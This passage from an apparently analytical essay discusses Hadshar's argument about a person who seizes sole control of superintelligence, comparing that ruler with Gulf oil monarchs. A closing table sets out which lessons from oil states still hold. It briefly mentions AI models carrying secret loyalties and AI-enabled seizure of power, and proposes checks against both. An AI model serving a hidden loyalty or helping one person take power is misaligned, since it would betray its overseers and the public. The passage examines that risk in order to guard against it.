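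Almost everyone would have a reason to prevent this, including powerful people who would lose out to a rival. Hadshar sees this as grounds for hope, and recommends measures such as training government AI to follow the law and checking models for secret loyalties. But people often fail to act together even when they share an interest. Most Kuwaitis regarded their parliament as necessary, yet hardly anyone protested when the emir suspended it.

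The starting point might also affect what a controller did afterwards. Someone who grew up in a democracy might believe in voting and restore it. But most Gulf rulers inherited their position, while the first person to control a superintelligence alone would probably have had to seize power. Hadshar worries that people willing to do that are more likely than others to lack empathy. She accepts that a company chief who took over the world might give everyone the vote, but doesn't want to depend on it.

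### Which lessons still apply

| Lesson from oil states | For a sole controller | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers give up money more easily than power | Survives, and becomes stronger | Goods get cheaper, while a veto costs him as much as ever |
| The ruler decides who receives benefits | Survives | Nobody can overrule his choice, and nobody can leave |
| Citizens need control of the state before the money arrives | Survives, and becomes more urgent | Once he has sole control, they have no means of taking it back |
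| Organised threats lead rulers to share wealth | Weakens almost to nothing | No movement could overthrow him |
| Rulers must pay soldiers, officials and relatives | Weakens almost to nothing | Machines can replace them |
| Foreign powers can restrain a ruler or rescue him | Weakens, and disappears if he rules the world | He has no customers, patrons or rivals |
| Rulers repress critics in order to stay in power | Weakens | He is safe anyway, though pride, spite or ideology may still make him cruel |
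| Benefits shrink when income falls | Reverses | Growing output makes the same benefits cheaper every year |
| A ruler's death can undo his policies | Reverses, if AI preserves his values | His choices, good or bad, could outlast him |
| Rulers cannot make promises that bind them | May reverse | AI might enforce a promise permanently, if he chose to make one |
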